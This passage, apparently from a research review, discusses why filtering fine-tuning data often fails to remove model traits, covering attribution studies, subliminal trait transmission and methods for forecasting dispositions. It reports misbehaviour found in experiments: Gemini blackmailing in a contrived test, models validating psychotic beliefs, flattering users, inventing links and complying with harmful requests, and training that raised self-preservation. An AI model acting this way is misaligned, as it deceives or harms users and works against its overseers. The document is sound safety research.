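Refusal was the exception. Filtering with the probe or the judge reduced it the most, and the probe needed much less compute. Rosser and Lee confirmed the cause by adding examples instead of removing them. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems refused no more than the midtrained model. When they added the 25% of examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned.

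The coding-only model still leaned liberal and presented both sides, although it had seen no examples on political or ethical subjects. It also used more bold text and validated feelings more often, but these increases were smaller than with the full dataset. If almost any part of the data can bring out a behavior, removing a tenth of the data will not remove the behavior, however accurate the scores are. The experiment therefore cannot show whether filtering failed because the scores ranked examples badly or because no small set of examples caused the behavior.

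Goodfire's success fits this pattern because it also concerned whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusal seems to depend on a recognizable kind of example that differs from most of the data. Flattery and deception may not work the same way.

### The positive control

To show that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, which produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to remove 6,000 of the 12,000 examples and retrained on the rest.

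| Method of removal | Misaligned replies | Financial examples removed | Harmless examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 13.9% | 3,019 | 2,981 |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% | 4,249 | 1,751 |
| Activation method | 6.1% | 4,058 | 1,942 |
| Probe | 2.7% | 4,583 | 1,417 |
| Language-model judge | 0.0% | 5,837 | 163 |
| All the financial advice | 0.0% | 6,000 | 0 |

The judge and the probe clearly passed, so these methods can work, and the failures on ordinary behaviors had another cause. EK-FAC, the only influence function in the comparison, beat random removal by just 1.8 percentage points, which is about what chance alone would produce with 800 replies per model. EK-FAC also removed more of the financial advice than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment. An influence function should instead find the examples with the greatest effect,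 even when it identifies fewer of the bad ones.

This conflicts with Paulo and colleagues, who found EK-FAC useful for the same kind of misalignment in a model from the same family. Their query contrasted good and bad replies to the same question, which may have helped, and they averaged over 12 training runs. At a minimum, the disagreement means that developers cannot rely on EK-FAC without testing it in their own setting.

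The control is also much easier than the main experiment. Half the data was bad, and all of the bad data concerned one subject and could be told apart from casual conversation by reading it. In the main experiment, the judge had instructions to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference and hedging. That is an odd way to search for text about feelings, and it may have made the judge miss some obvious candidates. However, the same instructions, with only the description of the behavior changed, worked almost perfectly in the control.

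### Behaviors the model already had

Filtering fine-tuning data cannot remove a behavior that the model learned earlier. Rosser and Lee thought this was the most likely explanation for most of their results. The midtrained model often lost track of the question, and only 14.5% of its answers were usable assistant replies, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. A model that rambles will rarely present both sides of an issue, even if it would do so whenever it did answer.

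To test this, they started the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", and separately compared only the usable answers. Each step moved its scores toward those of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviors the gap closed. A clear difference remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal. In another test, they cut off a response from the published OLMo 3 model just before a behavior appeared, then had both that model and the midtrained one continue it. The midtrained model also showed most of the behaviors, but not refusal or validating feelings.

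In a comment on the study that supports this explanation, O'Brien, who works on pretraining for AI safety, wrote that much of OLMo's midtraining data seems to resemble its final SFT data and that the line between the two stages is becoming blurred. Rosser and Lee had already repeated some experiments on a version of OLMo 3 without midtraining, which they fine-tuned for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for validating feelings at 10%, but still less well than they had expected. The models that showed less of a behavior were often worse assistants in general, so even this improvement is uncertain.

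Earlier learning does not fully explain why filtering failed. In the researchers' own tests, fine-tuning did teach the model to validate feelings, and even after midtraining, removing the examples most likely to be responsible made no difference. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers seven possible reasons for such failures.

The result for bold text is less certain. Rosser and Lee deleted the markers for bold from the training data, and the model used bold as often as before. A reader attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and reported that removing bold had an effect when it covered the right data and not only the coding examples. The reader also found that the midtrained model already used bold in 69% of its answers, against 29% in the original study, which would leave the model much less to learn from fine-tuning. The replication used different questions,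 and the reader warned that it might contain subtle errors, so it weakens the original finding but does not overturn it.

If a disposition comes from an earlier stage, developers could filter the data for that stage instead. O'Brien describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues removed almost all discussion of AI from the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtering only modestly improved results on a simple test of misalignment. Adding synthetic text about AI behaving well improved alignment far more.

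## Why a trait can survive the removal of the data that teach it

Filtering can fail even when a model learns a trait entirely from the data that developers filter. If any large enough part of that data can teach the trait, removing a single example has almost no effect, although removing all of the data would remove the trait. An influence function that estimated these leave-one-out effects perfectly would give every example a negligible score, so developers could not use the scores to decide what to remove.

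### A numerical case

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 1,000 flattering replies, and each one closes 1% of the gap between the model's current rate of flattery and 100%. A model that starts at zero and trains on k of these replies ends up flattering at a rate of

1 − 0.99ᵏ

With all 1,000 replies, the rate is 99.996%. The table compares the sum of the replies' leave-one-out effects with the effect of removing them together. Effects are in percentage points.

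| Replies removed | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Actual fall in flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 900 | 0.04 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 100.0 |

The scores are exactly right for single removals, but their sum is about 2,300 times smaller than the effect of removing the whole set. This is an extreme case of the underestimates that Koh and colleagues found for groups of similar examples. Nobody could check the single scores by retraining. If the rate of flattery varied between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, measuring one reply's effect would take about 4 billion runs with the reply and 4 billion without it.

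The same replies would be easy to trace if there were only 10 of them. The model would flatter 9.6% of the time. Removing any one reply would lower that rate by 0.9 points, and the 10 reductions would add up to 9.1 points, nearly the whole effect. An example's score therefore depends on how many others teach the same thing, even if the replies themselves are equally flattering.

Replacing examples has a much larger effect than removing them. Suppose the developer swaps 100 randomly chosen flattering replies for frank ones, each of which reduces the rate of flattery by 1% of its current value. The rate falls to about 90%. Deleting the same 100 replies lowers it by only 0.007 percentage points, because none of the remaining examples reduce flattery.

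### Seven explanations for failed filtering

Researchers at Google DeepMind came across the problem in their own models. They had fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and skipped later stages such as reinforcement learning. On tests of alignment, refusal and cheating at programming tasks, these models scored much like the production versions. The researchers concluded that SFT is a good stage at which to change Gemini's behavior, but they did not extend this conclusion to other model families.

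The obvious way to intervene is to filter the SFT data, and this often worked surprisingly badly. In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind set out seven possible reasons:

- **Simple generalization.** Some of the remaining examples show the trait too mildly for a filter to catch, and the model generalizes from them to stronger forms.
- **Subliminal learning.** The responses come from a teacher model with the same starting parameters as the student, and they pass on its traits whatever they are about.
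- **A persona from pretraining.** Some SFT data, such as statements that the model is Gemini, lead it to adopt a character it met in pretraining, including traits that the SFT data never show.
- **A persona inferred from SFT.** The model works out what kind of assistant would have written all the responses, and that kind of assistant has the trait.
- **Underspecification.** The SFT data do not settle how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
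- **Bad prompts.** The prompts themselves cause the trait, as a dataset full of trick questions might, even if every response is faultless.
- **Lock-in.** Pretraining has fixed the trait, and any SFT data would bring it out.

A trait can also survive through subliminal learning, which Weckbecker and colleagues tried to filter out of lists of numbers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that such lists can pass on broad misalignment as well as a preference for a particular animal. If this happens in ordinary SFT, filters based on what the text says would not detect it.

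Both persona explanations come from the persona selection model, which describes training as a search for the assistant character that best fits all the training data. On this view, a response about cooking can be evidence about how the assistant would behave under threat. Every response that fits the character adds a little support for the trait, so no small set of examples is responsible for it. Simple generalization is a more hopeful explanation for developers, because a more sensitive filter might eventually catch the mild examples.

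### Swapping responses between Gemini and OLMo

Engels and Nanda studied three traits that appeared in Gemini after SFT. Gemini expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. When it summarized documents dated 2026, it sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. It also used blackmail in a test scenario that the researchers describe as highly contrived.

To find the source of these traits, they compared Gemini's training procedure with OLMo 3's, which does not produce them. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data, changing only which model wrote the responses. One set was OLMo's original responses, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

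Date confusion and blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not with the original OLMo responses. This rules out lock-in for these two traits, since the same pretrained model lost them when the responses changed. The traits also appeared when Gemini answered OLMo's prompts, so Gemini's own prompts were not necessary. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to OLMo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

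The results also count against subliminal learning in its strict form, which requires the teacher and student to have the same starting parameters, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not. The student also showed less date confusion than its teacher but more blackmail, so it did not simply copy the teacher. The results don't rule out some other hidden signal that can pass between models with different starting parameters.

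Engels and Nanda then mixed the two sets of responses. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's responses, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as in the numerical case. A smaller share was enough to produce blackmail, although those results were noisier.

Next, they guessed which prompts might matter. Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date on 734 of the 10,000 prompts and involved role-play on 540. The table shows what happened to date confusion when they changed the responses to the date prompts, and to blackmail when they changed the responses to the role-play prompts.

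| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | OLMo's responses | present |
| OLMo's responses | Gemini's responses | absent |
| dropped | Gemini's responses | present, almost unchanged |

The first and last rows show a real case of redundancy. Gemini's responses to the 734 date prompts were enough to produce date confusion. Its responses to the other 9,266 prompts were also enough, which is why dropping the date prompts had almost no effect.

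The last row shows that the trait did not need the date prompts, so the middle row should not be read as showing that the trait came from them. Replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's removed one source of date confusion, but it also added 734 examples of a model dealing with dates sensibly. Those examples overrode whatever the model would have inferred from the other responses. A successful replacement therefore shows where new data can change the trait, but the trait may also have come from other data.

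Blackmail had even more sources. Engels and Nanda think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that this tendency carries over from the role-play responses. But almost every other change they tried also affected blackmail. Even adding Gemini's responses to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, raised it. Role-play may well be an important source, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from the others. For date confusion, none of the other sets of prompts had more effect than a random set of the same size would have.

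When the researchers removed the obvious examples of date confusion and blackmail, the model learned these behaviors from the rest of the data instead. They could not tell whether it had inferred a persona or generalized from milder examples. They do argue against the simplest persona explanation, in which the model has a single variable for how much it resembles Gemini, because the three traits responded differently to the same changes.

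They did not use influence scores to choose the prompts, so the study doesn't test whether an influence function would have found them. It does help explain why filtering by influence so often disappoints. As Engels and Nanda point out, attribution methods usually try to simulate removing a small amount of data, which is the wrong test if any large enough subset would cause the behavior. The same problem could explain some of the failures Rosser and Lee reported for OLMo.

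### Rewriting influential examples

If replacement works where removal fails, influence scores might still be useful for choosing which training data to replace. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: OLMo 2 in two sizes, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

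For the query, they used 300 questions with abstaining replies. Most of the questions had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They scored each model's SFT data with EK-FAC and took the top and bottom 2.5% of examples. The scores predicted that extra weight on the "helpful" end would increase abstention and extra weight on the "harmful" end would reduce it. One helpful example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with an explanation that a fictional character has none. One harmful example pairs a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

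The researchers changed the selected examples in four ways and retrained each model with the data in the same order:

- They deleted the examples.
- They doubled the examples' weight.
- They replaced the responses with abstentions, drawn from a varied set of templates.
- They replaced the responses with ones that encouraged the model to answer.

Deleting or doubling the selected examples had small effects that varied during training and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce a consistent relationship between weight and abstention. Rewriting the responses could increase or decrease abstention, and rewriting the selected examples had a much larger and more lasting effect than rewriting random ones.

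Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals on OLMo 2 7B. The table gives scores on two sets of harmful requests, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, where a higher score means a safer model. With the original data, the model scored 0.792 and 0.841.

| Change | WildJailbreak, helpful end | WildJailbreak, harmful end | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, helpful end | HarmBench, harmful end | HarmBench, random |
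|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the helpful end and deleting the harmful end gave identical scores on both tests, although the influence scores predicted opposite effects. Rewriting responses to comply changed the scores much more, but so did rewriting random examples the same way. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the helpful end, and more than rewriting the harmful end. Influence made a clearer difference when the researchers rewrote responses to refuse. Rewriting the helpful end raised the WildJailbreak score by 0.088, while rewriting random examples raised it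 by 0.003. However, rewriting the helpful end also lowered the model's score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252.

### Whether rewriting vindicates the ranking

An influence score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight. Rewriting the example changes its gradient instead, so the success of rewriting cannot confirm that prediction, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Deleting or doubling an example does change its weight, but those tests gave weak and inconsistent results.

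Redundancy could partly explain the deletion results. If many examples teach abstention, accurate scores would all be tiny, and deleting 2.5% of the data would have little effect however well the researchers chose it. Changes in the wrong direction could then be chance variation around effects close to zero. But a ranking with no information in it could produce the same results, so they cannot show that the scores were accurate.

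A simpler account of the rewriting results is that influence scores find examples on the right topic. Rewriting the answer to a question about an unknowable fact teaches the model more about abstention than rewriting the answer to a request for a recipe. If only the topic matters, the sign of the score is irrelevant, and the results from both ends of the ranking support this. Examples at each end involved unanswerable questions more often than the training data as a whole did, and rewriting the answers at either end to abstain increased abstention.

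Luo and colleagues tested the topic account by selecting examples using a direction in the model's activations that tracks whether a question is unanswerable. This selection did about as well as influence when they rewrote responses to discourage abstention, but much worse when they rewrote responses to encourage it. They suggest this is because many of the examples chosen by activations already had abstaining responses, which left little to change. Influence also gave larger and more lasting effects than TRAK and other gradient-based methods.

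So the ranking reflects more than the topic, but the extra information may be fairly simple. The top-ranked examples could just be ones that answer questions calling for abstention, which a language model could look for by reading the data. Comparing them with examples chosen that way would show how much the gradients add. For now, the study supports using influence scores to decide which examples to rewrite, but gives little reason to trust the scores' signs or sizes.

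The researchers also recalculated the influence scores after rewriting, and the formerly harmful examples became helpful. This is a weak check on the method because the new responses were abstentions, like the replies in the query, so their gradients were bound to be closer to the query's.

### Attribution fades in image generators

Redundancy should grow with the size of the dataset, and image generators offer a way to measure this. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) regenerated an image from the same noise with each training item left out in turn, and recorded the largest change. If even the largest change is small, no single item is responsible for the image.

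Retraining a model for each omission would have taken far too much compute, so the study used models that allow images to be removed without retraining. Each model averages several smaller diffusion models, called components, and each training image is assigned to a different combination of them. Removing an image's influence completely requires only dropping the components that trained on it. Every other image remains in at least one component, because the combinations are all different and the same size. Few components are needed, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly as components are added. With 20 components and 10 for each image, there are 184,756 combinations, more than enough for the largest dataset in the study.

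Dai and Gifford trained 24 such models on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. The more images a model had trained on, the less its output changed when one was left out. This held whether they compared pixels or used a neural network to compare what the images showed, and also when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist.

To check whether the effect shrank because of redundancy or only because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, they divided a collection of digits into 96 parts and removed one part at a time, which kept the share removed constant. The effect still shrank as the dataset grew from 256 images to 8,192. They also retrained 1,280 ordinary diffusion models from scratch, each without one image, and found the same decline as the dataset grew from 256 to 1,024 images, so the finding doesn't depend on their unusual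 design.

As the training data grew, resemblance became a less reliable sign of what had caused a generated image. For an image from a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match in the training data was a fifteenth-century painting that may be by Robert Campin, and removing Campin's works changed the image considerably. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another generated image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the image largely the same. It is also easy to mistake influential text for the cause of a model's reply because the two seem to share a theme.

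Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features that matter to a model appear many times in a large dataset, so losing any one source makes no difference. In an interview for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai said that if a developer removed every David Hockney painting from the training data, parodies of *A Bigger Splash* and glimpses of it in other pictures might still let the model produce something like it. If the conjecture is right, removing near-duplicates would make outputs easier to attribute. The effect should also occur in other kinds of model, because the redundancy is in the data, but their experiments did not include language models.

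These results concern single items, people and artists, but removing a larger group can still matter. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that, on two small collections, removing 1,000 random training images barely changed the generated pictures, while removing the 1,000 that a modified form of TRAK ranked highest changed them noticeably. One car became something between a car and a horse. Attribution can therefore find an influential group even when no member would matter alone, as long as the group is large enough to include most of the redundant examples.

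Language models show some sign of the same problem. *Traceprop* (2026) reports almost no attribution signal from any method when researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on a task it could already partly do. Its explanation is that such a model relies on features it already has and hardly depends on any one fine-tuning example. The redundancy is between pretraining and fine-tuning rather than within one dataset. But the effects may only have been small compared with the noise, since MAGIC accurately predicted the effects of small removals when Ilyas and Engstrom held the random choices in training fixed.

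### Finding a trait spread thinly through a dataset

A developer might still be able to identify a trait that no single example reveals by looking for a weak pattern across the whole dataset. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), using a setting where simpler methods struggle. In that setting, a student model trained on a teacher's responses can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits even after developers filter out the responses that obviously show them.

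Rosser and colleagues tested their method, GradDiff, on datasets that each contained a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Each dataset had a clean counterpart for comparison. They report that GradDiff could identify the hidden preference without anyone specifying what to look for. The detailed results here come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, so the figures are less certain than others in this literature. According to Barlark, GradDiff returned the themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, while a rival method based on activations returned themes less obviously connected to the four subjects.

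Someone still has to interpret these clues. British spelling suggests the United Kingdom to a reader who already knows the answer, but it could also come from a dataset with many British writers. Even so, a developer who doesn't know that anything is wrong can use a list of themes to decide what to test the model for.

The researchers also tried to remove the preference after identifying it. They ranked the documents with several methods and replaced the top 1% with their clean counterparts. Barlark reports the share of replies that mentioned the favored subject afterward.

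| Documents replaced | Replies mentioning the subject |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Random 1% | 61% |
| 1% chosen by a language-model judge | 54% |
| 1% chosen by MAGIC | 37% |
| 1% chosen by SwapMagic | 31% |

SwapMagic is the researchers' own method, designed for replacing documents. It halved the rate by changing 1% of the data, which means the preference was less evenly spread than it looked. If every document had contributed equally, changing the best 1% would have done no better than changing a random 1%. The judge did worse than both gradient methods here, but it beat every other method in the control experiment with risky financial advice, where anyone could recognize the bad examples. Attribution seems most useful when reading the data doesn't reveal which examples teach the trait.

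As in the Gemini experiments, replacing documents generally worked better than dropping them. Replacing random documents also reduced the preference, so some of the benefit came from adding clean data. The researchers describe their setting as unrealistically favorable. A developer with an ordinary dataset would have no clean counterpart for each document. The methods were also slow and expensive to run.

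A successful intervention also does not prove that the trait was in the data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on lists of random numbers that no teacher model had written. They estimated how much each token would move a model toward naming a chosen animal as its favorite, and used the estimates to choose which tokens to leave out of the training loss. This changed the animal that the models named, although nothing in the numbers favored any animal. When a dataset has enough tokens with small, random effects, researchers can use influence scores to select a subset that moves a model in almost any direction. The tokens that worked differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds.

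## Forecasting dispositions before training, 2025 to 2026

To forecast a disposition with an influence function, a developer has to use gradients from an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model, because the trained model doesn't exist yet. Most recent forecasting attempts have avoided gradients. They examine how the untrained model represents the data, or use the results of other training runs.

### Why a forecast is harder than an explanation

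Forecasts can go wrong when they use gradients from an earlier point in training, as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 show. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the query is again the loss at a test point of 3. At the start, all four numbers pull θ up toward the test point, and 10 pulls hardest, so a forecast made there ranks 10 as the most helpful example. Once θ has reached the mean of 4, extra weight on 10 moves it further from the test point, so the influence function ranks 10 as the most harmful. Each ranking is correct for small changes at the point where it is calculated.

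A forecast of the total change can also be far off. With a step size of 0.5, two training steps take θ from 0 to 3, and the test loss falls from 4.5 to 0. If the starting gradients are assumed to hold for both steps, the predicted fall is 12.

Forecasting also requires predicting what a model will learn from the whole dataset, whereas attribution ranks the examples behind a behavior that someone has already noticed. Researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, encountered this problem in OLMo 3 7B, which had begun to validate users' psychotic beliefs after preference training. The training pair with the highest attribution score favored compliance, as expected, but the pair with the lowest score favored refusal. Because every ranking has a top and a bottom, the scores could not explain why the examples of compliance had prevailed over those of refusal.

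### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method for finding these vectors needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The method takes the model's average activations for replies that show the trait and subtracts the average for replies that do not.

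To forecast the effect of a dataset, one measures how far its responses lie along this direction compared with what the model would have written anyway:

forecast = v · (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

Here v is the persona vector, xᵢ is a training prompt, yᵢ is the response in the dataset, and ŷᵢ is the model's own response. The activations, a, come from the model before fine-tuning. Subtracting the model's own response matters because mildly flattering data could make a very flattering model less flattering. Kowal and colleagues used the same difference to rank individual examples, and Goodfire extended the idea to preference data with its probe for OLMo 2.

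The forecast has no natural units. A positive value does not guarantee that the trait will increase, because v may also contain something most datasets share, such as a general style of writing. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing many datasets on one trait. A developer who uses this approach must first fine-tune the same model on some known datasets to learn how the size of the forecast relates to the size of the change.

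### Predicting changes in values

The MATS researchers tried to avoid those extra training runs. They kept the dataset fixed and forecast which of 265 values would rise or fall the most relative to the others. They ranked the values by how often the model favored each one across about 44,000 questions that forced a choice between two values. In OLMo 3, the ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and preference training. It changed little during reinforcement learning, which covered only tasks with checkable answers.

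They compared three ways of representing the training data: activation differences like those above, gradients of the training loss with respect to the activations, and embeddings from a separate model that turns text into numbers. In most cases, the forecasts correlated positively with the actual changes. Activations gave the most consistent results and did best for preference training, while embeddings did better for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a dataset of faulty code, the embeddings reflected only ordinary programming and gave no useful forecast, but the forecasts from activations correlated moderately with the resulting decline in some safety-related values. Using 1% of a dataset gave much the same forecasts as using all of it, so the relevant signal must have been spread widely through the data.

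Much of this success may come from detecting whether a dataset encourages refusal, and the method may provide little information about other values. Many of the values rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, and a forecast based on only a few shared directions sometimes did slightly better than one that used the full vector for each value.

The method also failed on a dataset meant to make models harmless. The accepted responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make the model safer. But the model became less safe, because even the accepted responses were much less safe than the model's own responses would have been. The MATS researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive, and they did not try to forecast how large the changes would be.

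### Simulating fine-tuning with activations

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast actual rates of behavior. They averaged the untrained model's activations on the training texts, multiplied the average by a strength α, and added the result to the model's activations while it answered test questions. They used the altered model's answers as the forecast. This took roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

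The datasets contained hidden preferences, as in subliminal learning. People and language models had removed any text that seemed related to the favored subject. Wang and colleagues then asked Qwen3-14B about its favorite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often the model named the favored subject.

| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
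| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Keyword search and a language-model judge predicted a rate of zero in every case, but a forecast of no change would have been a better baseline. The method beats that baseline easily for pandas and the United Kingdom, slightly for Reagan, and not for New York.

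These figures also overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who has not yet trained the model can't know which value is best. In a test with the Reagan data, an α of 1 or 2 gave forecasts of 15% to 21%, and an α of 3 often made the output nonsensical.

The safety forecasts had a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two sets of ordinary instructions and two sets of code, then measured how often it gave unsafe answers. They had forecast that the instructions would increase unsafe answers more than the code would, but the code increased them more. The method can also test only for behaviors someone has thought to ask about.

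### Predictive data debugging

In June 2026, Goodfire announced predictive data debugging, a method for finding behaviors that nobody has specified in advance. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes the method in detail, using Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, which contains about 260,000 pairs of accepted and rejected responses.

Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The procedure has four steps:

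1. Run both responses in every pair through the model and record which features are active in each.
2. Combine features that tend to occur together into clusters, because a single feature is often too narrow to describe a behavior.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which one was accepted.
4. For each group of pairs and each feature cluster, calculate how much more often the features appear in accepted responses than in rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for all the other pairs.

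Suppose that refusal features appear only in the accepted response in 10% of pairs about crime fiction, and only in the rejected response in 40%. The difference is −0.30. If the difference for all other pairs is +0.05, subtracting it gives −0.35 for crime fiction, so we would expect training to make the model refuse less often on that subject. Subtracting the figure for other pairs is necessary because accepted responses may be longer in general and activate more features of every kind.

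Bhalla and colleagues also ran the analysis in reverse, starting with a type of prompt and looking for the features that separated accepted from rejected responses to it.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the forecasts by running the preference training on Llama 3.1 8B and comparing the model's replies before and after. The forecasts for feature clusters had an R² of 0.9, meaning that they accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. The forecasts tied to a type of prompt had an R² of 0.58. The researchers attribute the lower figure to how rare many of those prompt types are, at about 0.1% of the data.

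An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test is easier than forecasting a disposition in new situations. The prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and the researchers measured the outcome with the same features they used for the forecast. Preference training directly rewards a model for whatever distinguishes accepted from rejected responses, so those traits should become more common in its responses to similar prompts. Simple counts of words and formatting might predict some of the same changes.

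The behaviors that the method uncovered are stronger evidence of its usefulness:

- The data rewarded compliance with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. After training, models did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard tests.
- The model began to praise users who sent it nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics. Its scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.
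- It added more links when users asked for help with sensitive subjects, and almost all the links were invented.
- It became enthusiastic about writing a peculiar kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Few developers would have written a test for the last of these. However, Bhalla and colleagues present these cases as some of their most striking findings, so the cases do not show how often the method forecasts a behavior that then fails to appear. In a more controlled test, the researchers planted responses about goblins in 5% of the data. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its replies, and Goodfire reports that the method identified the planted behavior. This behavior is easy to detect, though, because specific words reveal it.

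A correct forecast did not always lead to a fix. The best remedy for lost refusals was to subtract a score for the unwanted concept from the training reward, which worked fairly consistently on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Among the narrower behaviors, even the best remedy gave a statistically reliable improvement only for the invented links. Removing the fan fiction from the preference data did not stop the model from learning to write it, and the researchers found a much larger collection of similar stories in OLMo's SFT data.

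Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its platform for companies that develop models, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Ai2 published its own account of the work in September 2026, explaining that the experiments depended on public checkpoints and training data. The account describes Goodfire's results but includes no replication of them.

### How training one propensity changes others

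Goodfire's R² measures how well a forecast works on prompts like those in the training data. Safety researchers worry more about side effects on other kinds of prompts, as in emergent misalignment. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) systematically measured such side effects for 24 propensities, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and self-preservation.

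They fine-tuned three models to show more of one propensity, using 50 example replies each time, and then measured the other 23. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained base version, and the much larger Nemotron 3 Super 120B. A language model rated the replies, and Hunter and colleagues converted its ratings into standardized units. They call the effect of training propensity A on another propensity B spillover:

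S(A → B) = score for B after training on A − score for B before

Some of the spillover was unwelcome. Training a model to say it was sentient raised its self-preservation by 1.10 units on average. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 units and made the models more punitive and less agreeable.

Hunter and colleagues then tested methods of predicting the spillover. For each method, the table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects, and the fine-tuning required.

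| Prediction based on | Rank correlation | Fine-tuning required |
|---|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 | other models, same propensity |
| Average spillover from training other propensities | 0.58 | same model, other propensities |
| A system prompt that asks for the propensity | 0.58 | none |
| Reinforcement learning for the propensity | 0.42 | same model, same propensity |
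| Claude Opus 5.5, best forecast | 0.35 | none |
| Training on neutral data | 0.34 | same model, neutral data |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 | none |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 | none |
| The effect of training B on A | 0.18 | same model, propensity B |

The second row shows that much of the spillover had little to do with the propensity being trained. Hunter and colleagues call this shared component "drift". In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was strongly toward the base model (correlation 0.88), which suggests that almost any fine-tuning undid some of the model's earlier training. Forecasting the same drift every time would have done better than Claude did with any theory.

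The system prompt result is the most useful one for a developer who has not trained anything yet. Telling a model in its system prompt to be cooperative and observing what else changes is quick, and it predicted the effects of fine-tuning fairly well. This works only for models that follow instructions, so the result covers two of the three models. Showing a model eight example replies in its prompt was less dependable, predicting the spillover well for the base model (0.67) but poorly for the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B (0.16).

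The agreement between models is more encouraging for forecasting than the earlier results on individual training texts, whose influence rankings often changed even when only the random seed was different. A smaller model may therefore be a fair guide to a dataset's broad side effects, even if it does not reliably show which examples cause them.

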